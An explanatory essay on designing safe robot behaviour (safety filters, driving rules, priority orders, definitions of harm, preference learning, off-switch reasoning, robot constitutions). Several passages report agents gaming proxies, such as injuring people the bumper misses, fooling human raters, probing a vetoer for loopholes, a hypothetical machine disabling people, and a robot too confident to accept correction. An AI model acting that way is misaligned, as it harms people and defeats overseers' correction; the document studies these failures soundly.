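Suppose the delivery robot's filter contains the rule "never pass within a metre of a person at more than walking pace". The policy scores squeezing past at 48, going round at 40 and waiting below 40. The filter rejects squeezing past, so the robot goes round, which is the next option. Dargasz distinguishes filters like this one, which check the agent's choice, from *pre-shields*, which remove the forbidden options before the agent chooses. Neither kind uses the return, so the filter would still reject squeezing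 past even if it earned a million points.

Real robots choose speeds and directions, not items from a list, so their filters often use a *control barrier function*. This is a number h that measures how far the robot is from breaking the rule, such as its distance from the nearest person minus one metre. The filter requires that

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

which limits how fast h may shrink. With α at 1 per second, a robot three metres from a person standing still has h = 2 and may approach at up to 2 metres per second. At one and a half metres it may approach at 0.5 metres per second, and at one metre not at all. Among the movements that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the policy wanted. If the person walks towards the robot, h shrinks anyway, and the robot may have to back away.

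Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, attached a filter of this type to a robot-arm model and ran 1,600 simulated trials among obstacles. The model avoided collisions in 23.1% of trials without the filter and 91.2% with it. It also finished 55.5% of its tasks instead of 49.1%, because collisions ended fewer attempts. In one group of tasks, however, success fell from 49.5% to 39.0%, although the share finished without a collision rose from 20.8% to 38.2%. Some of these tasks failed because the model kept reaching for an object that the filter blocked it from touching.

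In theory, a filter that covers the whole arm and has the position of every object should prevent all collisions. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the collisions that still occurred to obstacles the sensors did not detect, objects that slipped in the gripper, and a quirk of the simulator. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) similarly reports that filters given the exact positions of obstacles worked more reliably than filters that had to infer them from images. Collision rates with the image-based filters stayed high on some tasks.

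A filter that has learned what to block can also learn the wrong rule. Dargasz trained one on a map where a person always stood on the left of two bridges, then moved the person to the right bridge. The filter did not flag the danger, and the robot pushed the person into the river in 438 of 1,000 runs. A newly trained filter stopped the pushing, but the robot kept to its old route, as in the blocked-bridge experiment, and made only 586 deliveries.

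### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Engineers can avoid that kind of failure by writing the rules themselves. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes a set of driving rules called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*. The rules aim to ensure that the car never causes an accident for which it is to blame. They don't aim for absolute safety, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop other cars from swerving into it, and a ban on getting into that position would amount to "staying in the garage".

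They also argue that test driving could not establish this, because the accidents are too rare to test for, just as they are too rare to learn from. A car that caused one death per hundred million hours, ten times the rate they expect the public to accept, would still have a 37% chance of completing a hundred million hours of tests without a death. Any change to the software also produces a new system, so the testing would have to start again.

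One of the basic rules sets a following distance. It assumes the worst reasonable case, in which the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes a time ρ to respond and may even speed up before it does, then brakes just as hard. Leaving out the lengths of the cars, and assuming that the rear car takes longer to stop, their formula simplifies to

$$d_{\min} = \rho\,v_\rho + \frac{v_\rho^2 - v_f^2}{2b}, \qquad v_\rho = v_r + \rho\,a$$

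where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the strongest acceleration and b the strongest braking.

The same rule can govern the delivery robot as it approaches someone standing still on the pavement, whose speed v_f is 0. Suppose the robot travels at 2 metres per second, responds in half a second, accelerates at 1 metre per second squared and brakes at 2. Then v_ρ is 2.5, and the robot must keep 1.25 + 1.56, or about 2.8 metres, away. At 1 metre per second it needs only 1.3 metres. So the robot has to slow down or steer aside as it gets closer, and the formula has no term for how late it is.

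Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave regulators to set the constants in the rule, the response time and the braking limit. If the regulator assumes brakes twice as strong, the robot is allowed to come within about 2 metres of a pedestrian at full speed, and deliveries get faster. Regulators are still trading safety against time, but they do it once, before anyone is in the robot's way. The robot can't change the constants for a particular pedestrian because a parcel is overdue.

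The guarantee covers only planning, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat perception separately. It also rules out only crashes that would be the car's fault. The rules require caution where a parked vehicle could hide a child, but a car can follow every rule and still hit someone in a crash that another driver caused.

### A strict order of priorities

Another design ranks objectives the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. A *lexicographic* robot chooses the option with the least expected harm and uses the return only to break ties. If squeezing past carries a 1% risk of harm and going round carries none, it goes round even if the detour takes a week.

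Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, train robot models in roughly this order. They score each moment with a safety margin, which is positive when the robot is safe and negative when it has broken a rule. A second network then estimates the lowest margin still to come if the robot acts as safely as it can:

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \gamma^t\,\ell(s_t)$$

Here ℓ is the margin and γ is the discount factor. The minimum margin matters because a robot that keeps two metres from everyone for a minute and then hits somebody still has a good average. Training strengthens only what helps with the task where the robot can stay safe, according to the estimate, and only what restores safety elsewhere.

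In five simulated settings, Tayal and Nambi's method had an unsafe cost 21% to 74% lower than SafeVLA's, and more of its runs reached the goal without any violation. They also fed the same safety estimates into an ordinary penalty. On the one robot they tested this way, 33% of runs succeeded without a violation, compared with 54% under the priority order. Their method's best result in any setting was still only 68%. Training that puts safety first doesn't guarantee safe behaviour afterwards, because the network that estimates the safety margin can be wrong.

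### When a large enough weight will do

A large finite penalty sometimes gives the same result as a strict order. Suppose the robot has a finite number of policies. Let R be the largest difference in return between any two policies, and let Δ be the smallest nonzero difference in expected harm. With any penalty above R/Δ, the less harmful of two policies always scores higher. In the delivery example, R is 8 and Δ is 0.01, so the threshold is again 800 points.

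Dargasz tried this in the bridge world with a method from Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. It searches for the smallest weight on moral rewards at which every policy with the highest total return also collects the most moral reward. Before weighting, a delivery and a rescue from the river each earn 1 point, and pushing someone off a bridge loses 1 point. A weight of 0.53 was enough from the usual starting state, but it had to be 3.56 to cover every state. The hardest case was an agent one step from its destination that had to turn back for someone drowning, because the delivery was worth almost a full point there, while the reward for the rescue was several steps away and therefore discounted more.

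Dargasz then trained an agent with a weight of 3.45, slightly below that figure, and compared it with a rule-following agent, which works out its duties from facts such as "someone is in the water". The rule-following agent had learned from a simulated moral judge that rescuing people takes priority over not pushing them, and that both take priority over the delivery. The table also includes two tests in which Dargasz trained both kinds of agent on one map and then changed the map. Each row covers 1,000 runs.

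| Test | Agent | Deliveries | People pushed | Rescues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same map as in training | Weighted | 1,000 | 0 | 874 of 874 |
| Same map as in training | Rule-following | 1,000 | 44 | 631 of 631 |
| People now fall in at a different place | Weighted | 1,000 | 7 | 61 of 791 |
| People now fall in at a different place | Rule-following | 1,000 | 0 | 99 of 396 |
| Person now stands on the other bridge | Weighted | 477 | 195 | none needed |
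| Person now stands on the other bridge | Rule-following | 1,000 | 438 | none needed |

On the familiar map, the weighted agent did better. All 44 pushes by the rule-following agent happened when its duties conflicted and its priorities required it to rush to the rescue. The weighted agent had learned that a drowning person would survive long enough for it to wait one step while the bridge cleared. The difference in rescues is weaker evidence, because the rule-following agent had often finished its delivery before anyone fell in.

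Dargasz regards the weighted agent's patience as overfitting, since nobody at a real river knows how long a stranger can stay afloat. But both agents had trouble on the changed maps. Dargasz could repair the rule-following agent by retraining only the parts that the change affected, whereas the weighted agent needed a new weight and complete retraining each time. When people fell in at a different place, for example, the required weight rose from 1.95 to 2.2. On a nine-by-nine grid with three bridges and four people, the search for a weight ran past its two-hour limit.

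So a finite weight can be enough when somebody can list every situation in advance. On a real pavement, two routes may differ in risk by one in a million or one in a trillion. Δ can then be arbitrarily small, so no finite weight is above R/Δ in every case. A defender of penalties may accept this, because it is sensible for a robot to ignore differences of one in a trillion, which a robot with a strict order of priorities can't do.

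### Every movement carries some risk

If going round the pedestrian carries a one in ten million chance of injury and waiting carries one in twenty million, the lexicographic robot will wait for as long as waiting remains slightly safer. An outright ban on risking injury is worse, because someone could trip over a parked robot, so the ban would forbid waiting too. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this problem for absolute moral rules in 2006, since a duty not to kill doesn't specify how much risk of killing is permissible.

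The obvious fix is to add a threshold, so that the rule forbids only actions whose risk exceeds, say, one in 100,000. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, objects that any particular number is arbitrary, and that once every available action exceeds the threshold, the rule gives no reason to prefer the least bad one. If the delivery robot's brakes fail and it must roll into one person or five, the rule forbids both options and doesn't favour hitting fewer people.

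The arbitrariness objection seems the weaker of the two. Speed limits are arbitrary in the same sense, and a town is still right to set one even if it can't prove that 30 is better than 31. The other objection is serious, and *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) offers a way around it. The agent calculates each action's expected breach of duty and rounds it to the nearest multiple of some unit. It then compares the rounded figures and breaks ties by ordinary expected value, which also counts harm.

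Suppose the robot rounds expected injuries to the nearest 0.001. Squeezing past at a 1% risk comes to 0.010 and going round comes to 0, so the robot goes round however much time squeezing past would save. If two routes have risks of 0.0003 and 0.00001, both risks round to 0, so the robot can choose the faster route. A 1 in 10,000 chance of running into a group of twenty schoolchildren comes to 0.002, which doesn't round to 0. A rule that ignored small probabilities might ignore this risk. When the brakes fail, the robot compares 1 expected injury with 5 and steers towards the single person.

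Rounding ignores small risks, which add up when a robot makes many passes. A pass with a risk of 0.0004 rounds to zero, but ten thousand such passes injure four people on average. Barrington suggests using a finer unit once an agent has taken some risk. For a fleet, this means keeping a running total of risk across all the robots, which is again a harm budget. But unlike the budget in the constrained decision process, it would apply on top of a ban on any single large risk, so it would not allow a robot to drive into somebody once every thousand trips.

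Barrington also admits that rounding breaks the *sure-thing principle*, which says that if you ought to do the same thing whether or not some fact is true, you ought to do it without knowing. In his example, a man points a revolver at a woman, and one of its hundred chambers is loaded. Firing only frightens her unless the loaded chamber is in line, in which case it kills her but saves many others. He ought not to fire in either case, since he may not kill for any benefit and has no reason to scare her. Yet if a 1% risk rounds to zero, he ought to fire as long as he doesn't know which chamber is in line. Barrington thinks this is acceptable for an agent that judges acts by more than their results. It is awkward for a robot, though, because a sharper camera could turn a permitted risk into a forbidden one, so a planner that optimises for speed might do better by not collecting the extra information.

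### Robots that freeze and rules that collide

A robot with a sensible threshold may still be unable to move. Suppose its planner allows for each pedestrian walking in any direction at 1.5 metres per second. In two seconds, each pedestrian could be anywhere within three metres of their current position. The possible positions of a handful of people then cover the whole pavement, so every path is over the threshold and the robot stops. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this as the *freezing robot problem* in 2010. They argued that predicting each person's path more accurately would not solve it, because every path through a dense crowd has someone on it. People get through crowds because others make room for them, so a planner should predict how people will respond to the robot as well as where they are heading.

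That gets the robot moving but adds a new risk, since someone who is looking at a phone or can't see may not step aside. Making the required distance depend on speed is less risky. With the figures used above, the following-distance rule requires 2.8 metres at full speed but only about 0.6 metres at 0.3 metres per second, so the robot can creep forward where it couldn't drive at full speed. A robot that freezes on a pavement mostly loses time, but freezing on a level crossing or in the middle of a road may put the robot and others in more danger than if it had kept going.

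Rules can also conflict, leaving no permitted action. Dargasz points out that if a designer sets the limits for pushing people and for letting them drown both to zero, a robot may have to break one of them. A priority order resolves the conflict, but it fixes the choice in advance for every case. Dargasz tested the rule-following agent in 1,000 runs that each began with one person drowning and another blocking the bridge, and made both outcomes uncertain. When the chance of drowning was 10% at each step, the agent reached the drowning person in time in 761 runs and pushed the other person off the bridge in 456. When the chance was 30%, it still rushed across, pushing someone in 450 runs, but saved the drowning person in only 413.

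A strict order can also be wasteful. On another map, someone was in the water but in no danger of drowning, and the agent could have delivered its parcel by taking a slightly longer route to them. Both the rule-following agent and the weighted one took the shortest route and left the parcel for later.

One reply is that the duty to rescue should come first only when a rescue is likely enough to succeed. Dargasz accepts that such a threshold may be morally important, and objects only to one that emerges by accident from the reward. An agent trained on expected returns might change its behaviour when the chance of drowning rises from 10% to 11%, though nobody chose that point or could defend it. With explicit rules, the people responsible for the robot at least have to state the threshold.

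### Whether duties make a machine safe

These difficulties concern narrow rules for narrow machines. D'Alessandro argues that a much more capable system might not be safe even if it followed *deontology*. A system could behave morally by some respectable theory and still endanger people, and he thinks that designers should favour safety when the stakes are catastrophic.

Many modern deontologists think causing harm is sometimes permissible, but that the reasons against it are much stronger than the reasons for providing an equal benefit. D'Alessandro describes how this view can lead to inaction. Almost anything a person does slightly changes when other people meet and conceive children, and therefore who is born. Those children will suffer some harms and enjoy some benefits. If the harms count for much more than the benefits, and causing harm is worse than allowing it, the safest course is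 to do as little as possible. The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill call this the *paralysis argument* and present it as a problem for deontology.

A paralysed machine would be useless but harmless. D'Alessandro worries about a machine whose rules also require it to prevent its own future wrongs. If it expected people to use it to create vast numbers of new beings, and its rules counted that as wrong, it might disable those people first so that it would commit fewer wrongs overall.

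He thinks the right answer to the paralysis argument is that causing harm is worse than allowing it only when the act raises somebody's risk of suffering harm, and changing who will be born doesn't do that to anyone. The worry about future wrongs also has an engineering answer, because it arises only if a machine treats "commit few violations" as a goal and plans towards it. A safety filter that only checks the next movement has no such goal. The delivery robot's filter would reject a movement that caused a collision, but it would never make the robot lock its owner in a cupboard to prevent a later one.

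D'Alessandro considers adding absolute safety limits to a moral system, so that it follows its theory unless doing so would break a limit. He argues that the problem of risk makes this harder than it sounds. He doesn't oppose such research, and thinks duty-based rules may work well in smaller systems.

Barrington is more hopeful about absolute limits, mainly because designers make mistakes. Suppose one reward function in a thousand contains an error that makes running someone over look worthwhile, and running someone over really is best in one situation in a million. When a robot calculates that it should drive into a pedestrian, the odds are about a thousand to one that the reward is wrong. A rule that blocks the action regardless of the calculation will therefore nearly always improve what the robot does. The argument is strongest for acts that are almost never right, such as killing large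 numbers of people, and weaker for small risks that a sensible courier takes every day.

The same rules could protect people while a robot is still learning, since it would not try the forbidden actions even once. Barrington adds that a system could have a duty not to interfere with its own off switch. It could then leave the switch alone even if it preferred to stay on, so its designers would not have to make it exactly indifferent to being turned off.

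Barrington proposes training such a system by punishing it for taking a risk even when nothing goes wrong. His example is a painkiller that cures a headache but has a 50% chance of killing the patient. The system should lose reward for prescribing it even if the patient recovers. The delivery robot would likewise lose points every time it squeezed past someone at full speed. This would remove much of the difficulty of learning from rare accidents, because the robot would be penalised on every pass instead of on one in 100,000, but somebody would still have to estimate the risk.

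His other proposal is to train two parts separately, a *maximiser* that suggests actions and a *vetoer* that refuses any that are too risky. The vetoer is a safety filter whose prohibitions are learned. The maximiser gradually learns not to suggest what the vetoer will refuse, but it may also learn which risks the vetoer misses. Barrington warns that a system will look for loopholes in a badly drafted prohibition, and that a ban on killing might lead it to make people so miserable that they take their own lives. A delivery robot forbidden to touch pedestrians could still save eight seconds by driving straight at them until they jump into the road.

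## Telling a machine what counts as harm

A rule against touching pedestrians is a stand-in for its designer's aim of preventing injuries. Penalties and budgets have the same weakness. The formulas so far used a term H that is 1 when the robot injures someone, but on a real pavement a program has to estimate H from the robot's measurements. The robot then avoids whatever the program counts as injury, which may differ from actual injury.

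### Stand-ins for injury

The simplest stand-in for harm is "collision detected", meaning that something has pressed the bumper switch. A cardboard box presses it too, but a wheel rolling over someone's toes doesn't. Suppose engineers drive the robot by hand and find that the switch registers 95% of injuries. That figure won't hold once a reward maximiser is driving. If a registered collision subtracts 1,000 points, the robot still earns 48 by running over the pedestrian's foot, compared with 40 for going round. Once the robot discovers this, training steers it towards the injuries that the switch misses.

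In a simulator, designers can read the positions of all the objects directly. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), a test of household robots, defines harm using a few such facts, including whether two bodies are touching, whether a stove is on, and whether the tip of a tool is inside an electrical socket. The test counts a dangerous scene as harmful if the scene's harm condition is met at any step, even if the robot stops afterwards. As a check, the researchers forced the simulator into the state each task required. Their program then reported harm in all 91 dangerous scenes and none of the safe ones.

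The same test needs a definition of refusing. Some robot models output only movements and can't decline in words, so they count as refusing if the gripper stays within 3 centimetres of its starting point and touches nothing. A robot that doesn't understand the instruction can therefore get the same result as one that recognises the danger.

Even a reasonable stand-in can differ from what people want. In Dargasz's thesis, the robot learned not to push people off the bridge, but it still stepped onto the bridge while somebody was on it, which the simulated moral judge counted as a violation. Both standards are defensible, because a robot that stops short of a person has hurt nobody, but its presence on a narrow bridge already puts them at risk. More training at not pushing wouldn't have stopped the violations, since the robot could avoid every push and still break the judge's rule.

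### Worse off than they would have been

Philosophers have looked for a definition that doesn't depend on bumpers or bridges. The most widely accepted one is the *counterfactual comparative account*, on which an action harms a person if they would have been better off had the agent not done it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula:

$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}$$

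The agent took action a in circumstances x, and the outcome was y. U measures how well off the person is, and ā is a *default action*, what the agent would otherwise have done. The formula goes through each outcome y* that the default might have led to, given what actually happened, and counts how much better off the person would have been. The "max" leaves out cases where they would have been worse off, so benefits can't cancel harms.

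Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. An agent rewarded for survival rates the two equally. But half of the patients treatment 2 kills would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, while treatment 1 has an expected harm of zero. If the agent instead maximises U − λh, where U is the reward and h is the harm, it chooses treatment 1 for any λ above zero. In a model of the drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found that a slightly lower dose reduced the benefit by 2% and the harm by 90%.

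Suppose the delivery robot's default is to go round, and the pedestrian's welfare is 1 if they are unhurt and 0.4 if they have a broken wrist. With 1,000 points deducted for each unit of harm, driving through and breaking the pedestrian's wrist scores 48 − 600 = −552. Because the formula doesn't mention touching, the robot also loses points if it frightens someone into the road and a car hits them. But a harmless fright might lower welfare only to 0.995, which loses the robot 5 points. Frightening the pedestrian out of the way then scores 43, against 40 for going round. To prevent this, the designer would have to count a fright as a greater loss of welfare or raise the weight on all harm.

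### Omissions, and victims who would have been hurt anyway

Taken literally, the counterfactual account implies that keeping your golf clubs harms a friend who would have been better off receiving them. Richens and colleagues avoid this by comparing an agent's action with a default action, so an agent that takes the default does no harm. Nobody owes the friend golf clubs, so the default is to keep them. But if the friend has already paid a shop for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, and a shop assistant who keeps them does harm.

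The same reasoning applies to the person lying on the icy pavement with a broken wrist. Driving past doesn't count as harming them if the machine is a delivery robot whose default is to carry on, but it does if the machine is a robot ambulance, whose default is to stop. The designer decided who owes help to whom when choosing the default, ā, so that judgement is an input to the formula rather than a result of it.

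A badly chosen default can hide real injuries. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug to which the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor has done no harm, which seems plainly false. Richens and colleagues reply that anyone asking whether the drug did harm means "compared with no drug", so that should be the default. This is fair, but it relies on whoever sets the default asking the right question. A robot company could choose "whatever our robots normally do" as the default, and if they normally squeeze past people at full speed, injuries caused that way would never count as harm.

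Another difficulty arises when something else would have hurt the victim anyway. Suppose the robot knocks a woman down a second before a speeding cyclist would have hit her and done the same damage. She would have been no better off if the robot had gone round her, so the harm comes to zero. Richens and colleagues handle this by blocking one causal path. They compare what happened with a world in which the robot goes round her but the cyclist still misses her, as he actually did because she was already on the ground. In that world she is unhurt, so the robot's harm is 0.6.

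But suppose the robot bumps her out of the cyclist's way, and she gets a bruise instead of a broken leg. If we again hold fixed that the cyclist missed her, the robot counts as having harmed her, even though it helped her. In this case the ordinary comparison gives the better answer. Richens and colleagues show that two such stories can have the same causal structure, and conclude that the question "did the agent do harm?" is ambiguous until somebody chooses which effects to include.

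Beckers and colleagues use a default level of welfare instead of a default action. They say an event harms someone if the person's welfare ends up below that level and the event caused this outcome rather than a better one. They apply this definition to an automated car that finds a stationary vehicle ahead and steers into the safety fence, injuring its passenger, Bob. His welfare is 0.5, compared with 0 if the car had done nothing and 1 if he had come out unhurt. The car harmed him, but not *strictly*, since doing nothing would have been worse. Bob objects that the car should have alerted him, because he could have steered round the obstacle. If he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him provided that "alert the driver" belongs on the list of options. The manufacturer wrote that list, and the definition doesn't determine what belongs on it.

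Richens and colleagues object that this definition counts some harmless choices as harmful. In their example, an officer doesn't swim out to a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. A second sniper would have shot the soldier if the officer had swum out. The soldier dies whatever the officer does, yet the officer counts as having harmed him, because the definition allows us to suppose that the second sniper would have held fire. Each side therefore has a counterexample to the other's definition. For a robot on a pavement, these puzzles matter less than the inputs both definitions need: a scale of welfare, a default and a model of cause and effect.

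### The camper and the arsonist

*Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (Herlau, 2022) presents a small problem in which lacking a concept of causation changes what an agent learns. Albert wants to camp in a dry forest. Camping carefully earns 10 points. Camping carelessly is easier and earns 20, but it sets the forest alight. Albert loses 100 points if the forest burns. An arsonist will burn it down whatever Albert does.

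Careful camping therefore returns 10 − 100 = −90 and careless camping 20 − 100 = −80, so a reward maximiser camps carelessly. Unlike the delivery robot with no penalty for injury, this agent has a large penalty for fire in its reward, but the penalty appears in both sums and so doesn't affect the choice. The same would happen on the pavement if the designer deducted 1,000 points whenever a pedestrian got hurt, no matter who hurt them. With the cyclist certain to hit her anyway, driving through would return −952 and going round −960.

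Herlau replaces the penalty for a fire with a penalty for being to blame for one. The first step is to find the fire's *actual causes*. Roughly, an event is an actual cause if, with some other facts set aside, the outcome would not have happened without it. If we set the arsonist aside, the forest would not have burned without Albert's careless campfire. The campfire is therefore a cause, even though the forest would have burned anyway. A careful campfire would not be a cause, because it makes no difference to whether the forest burns.

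The second step is to measure how far the agent could have affected each cause. Let T(a) be the expected number of steps until the event if the agent takes action a. Leaving out some refinements, the blame is

$$B = 1 - \frac{T(a)}{\max_{a'} T(a')}$$

An action gets a blame of 0.98 if it causes the event in one step when another action would have delayed it for fifty, and zero if it leaves the timing unchanged. The agent learns these times by trial and error, and it loses 100 points multiplied by the highest blame among the causes. In the version where the agent's actions always work, Herlau's trained agents estimated the blame at 0.989 for the careless campfire and 0.002 for the arsonist's fire.

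| Choice | For camping | Ordinary fire penalty | Return | Penalty weighted by blame | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | +10 | −100 | −90 | −0.2 | 9.8 |
| Careless | +20 | −100 | −80 | −98.9 | −78.9 |

The new penalty reverses the order. Herlau trained 50 ordinary Q-learning agents and 50 with the penalty, and tested each agent 100 times. On the original reward, the ordinary agents averaged −80.0, the score for burning down the forest, and the agents with the penalty averaged −90.0.

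The agent gets a lot of help. Herlau supplies the causal diagram, which already includes the arsonist as a separate cause, and the rule that connects what the agent observes to the diagram. Somebody also had to decide that fires are bad and how large the penalty should be. Nobody can draw a diagram in advance that includes every cyclist, loose paving stone and startled dog on a pavement. The agent would also burn the forest down if careless camping earned 200 points, because the reward would outweigh the penalty.

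The blame formula also assigns blame for failing to prevent harm, which is unexpected given its principle that nobody is to blame for what they didn't cause. Suppose Albert could ring the police and delay the arsonist from step 10 to step 100. If he doesn't ring, he gets a blame of 1 − 10/100 = 0.9 for a fire that somebody else started. Many people would agree that he should have rung. But the formula treats failing to prevent a fire much like lighting one, and the default action was meant to preserve the distinction between them.

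### Learning from comparisons

Instead of writing a definition, a designer can ask people to judge examples. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of an agent and asked which they preferred. A program then searched for a reward that would explain the answers, on the assumption that

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G_A - G_B)}}$$

where G is the total reward for what happens in each clip. From about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, for which nobody had written a reward.

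Suppose 60% of viewers comparing clips of an empty pavement prefer a trip that is eight seconds faster. Saving eight seconds then has a value of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which is 0.051 per second. Suppose also that 99% prefer a clip in which the robot goes round a pedestrian to one in which it drives through the pedestrian and saves eight seconds. Going round is then ahead by ln 99, or about 4.6, even after the loss of eight seconds, so avoiding the injury has a value of about 5.0. Saving 99 seconds has the same value, so the robot would drive through the pedestrian if the detour took two minutes.

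None of the viewers thinks that. The method infers how strongly people feel from how consistently they choose, but a near-unanimous vote against an injury doesn't show whether they think the injury is slightly or vastly worse than the delay. The designer can fix this case by adding clips in which the detour takes an hour, but must first notice the problem.

Viewers can also only judge what they see. In nearly every clip of the robot squeezing past at full speed, the trip is quick and nobody gets hurt, so many people will prefer those clips. In one early experiment, a simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball because, from that angle, people thought it was grasping the ball.

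Richens and colleagues prove a more general limit on rewards that depend only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, including rewards learned from human feedback. Under mild assumptions, for any such reward there is some change in the world after which an agent that maximises it will cause needless harm, even if it retrains. They call harm needless when another action would have left the person at least as well off on average with less harm. The proof does not estimate how likely such a change is. The problem is more of a concern in medicine than in delivery, because patients often die of their disease, whereas few pedestrians break a wrist for an unrelated reason just as a robot passes. A count of injuries near the robot will therefore usually be close to a count of the injuries it caused.

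### Reading the reward as evidence

The delivery robot has so far taken its reward as a complete statement of what matters. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed that a robot should treat a stated reward as evidence of what its designer meant. They called the method *inverse reward design*. The robot asks which true aims would have led a sensible designer to write this reward for the situations they had in mind:

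$$P(\text{aim} \mid \text{stated reward}) \propto P(\text{stated reward} \mid \text{aim}) \times P(\text{aim})$$

Suppose the designer tested the robot in an empty car park. Nobody could get hurt there, so the designer would have been equally satisfied with the same reward whether or not they cared about injuries. The missing injury term is therefore no evidence that they were indifferent. If the robot initially gave equal probability to an injury being worth 0, −100 or −10,000 points, it has no reason to change those probabilities. Driving through then scores 48 − 3,367 = −3,319 points on average, so the robot goes round.

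If the designer had tested the robot on a crowded pavement and still left injuries out of the reward, that would be evidence that they don't matter. If a designer who cared about injuries would forget the term only one time in a hundred, the robot would assign a 98% probability to injuries being worth nothing. But the remaining 2% chance that they matter still gives an average penalty of 99 points, so the robot goes round.

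This caution depends on the robot's starting assumptions. It must include "a person gets injured" among the things that might matter, and rate an injury as more likely to be bad than good. If it gave +10,000 and −10,000 equal odds, they would cancel out, and it would drive through. Planning for the worst of the possible aims solves that problem, and in a grid-world test Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot avoided lava that its designer had never considered. But if the car park also lacked puddles, fallen leaves and pigeons, a robot that assumes the worst about everything new would avoid those too, and would deliver few parcels in autumn.

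### Asking before acting

A robot that is unsure what people want has a reason to check with them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed this in another paper of 2017, on whether a robot would let a person switch it off. Let U be the true value of an action compared with the safe alternative. If the person knows U and allows the action only when it is positive, waiting for their answer is worth

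$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - c$$

where c is the cost of waiting. Acting straight away is worth E[U].

Suppose the robot is 95% sure that squeezing past this pedestrian is acceptable. If it is, squeezing past gains 8 points over going round. If it isn't, the robot loses 100 points. Squeezing past then has an average value of 7.6 − 5 = 2.6. Asking a remote operator avoids the mistake but takes three seconds, at a loss of one point per second. Its average value is 7.6 − 3 = 4.6, so the robot asks. Slowing down can be worthwhile for the same reason. Crawling for two seconds loses 2 points, but in that time the pedestrian may step aside or wave the robot through.

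If the operator takes six seconds to answer, asking is worth only 1.6 and the robot squeezes past without permission. It also stops asking as it becomes more confident. At 99.9% confidence, squeezing past is worth about 7.9 and asking about 5. Skipping the question is sensible if the confidence is justified, but Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2017 that a robot whose assumptions rule out the truth can become confident in something false and then have no reason to obey a correction. The calculation also assumes that the operator is right. An operator who answers hundreds of requests a day may approve them all without looking.

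Developers now build and test similar behaviour directly. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google DeepMind's model stops a humanoid robot when someone comes near and lets it resume work only once the area is clear. The robot can follow this rule without estimating what its designers want, but the rule suits a factory floor better than a busy pavement.

### Written constitutions

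Robots that run on language models can also take their standard of harm from written principles. Isaac Asimov invented the most famous ones in 1942, beginning with a law that a robot must not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. As late as 2009, roboticists objected that nobody could program a law written in English, but a language model can read one. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, call such a list of rules a *robot constitution* and put it at the start of the model's prompt.

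The Google DeepMind team generated most of its constitutions from examples. One model looked at photographs of ordinary homes and offices and proposed a dangerous change to each, such as adding a small child next to the robot. An image generator then edited the photograph to match. The first model wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones. Another program merged thousands of these rules into a shorter list. One of the resulting constitutions includes the rule "I should avoid actions that could cause harm, distress, or confusion to humans." This rule covers frightening pedestrians into the road, which a ban on touching people would not. Read literally, though, it also bans any action that risks harm, and no robot could obey that.

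To find such problems, a model looks for a situation in which a rule gives the wrong answer and then proposes an amendment. Asimov's first law would stop a robot surgeon from cutting a patient open, so the amended version tells the robot to minimise harm. This saves the patient, but it also turns a prohibition into a weighing of one harm against another. (It still gives no weight to the eight seconds.)

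Sermanet and colleagues tested the constitutions on ASIMOV, a set of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given scene. People supplied the reference answers. Amending one generated constitution raised agreement with those answers from 68.7% to 80.6%, and the best constitution reached 84.3%, higher than with no constitution or a human-written one. That leaves disagreement on about one question in six, but the set includes deliberately difficult cases, so this doesn't mean that one robot movement in six would be unsafe.

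### Later ASIMOV tests

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) expanded the benchmark, with many of its scenarios based on reports from American emergency departments. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the likely injury, rate its severity and predict what would happen if the robot told the grandmother.

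| Part of the test | Size | Results, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the likely injury from a text | 319 scenarios | 92.3% correct, average of three leading models |
| Predicting how an action changes the risk | same scenarios | 74% correct for the top model |
| Finding the last moment to prevent an injury in a video | 287 videos | Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average |
| Pointing only at objects the robot can safely handle | 164 images | Models broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

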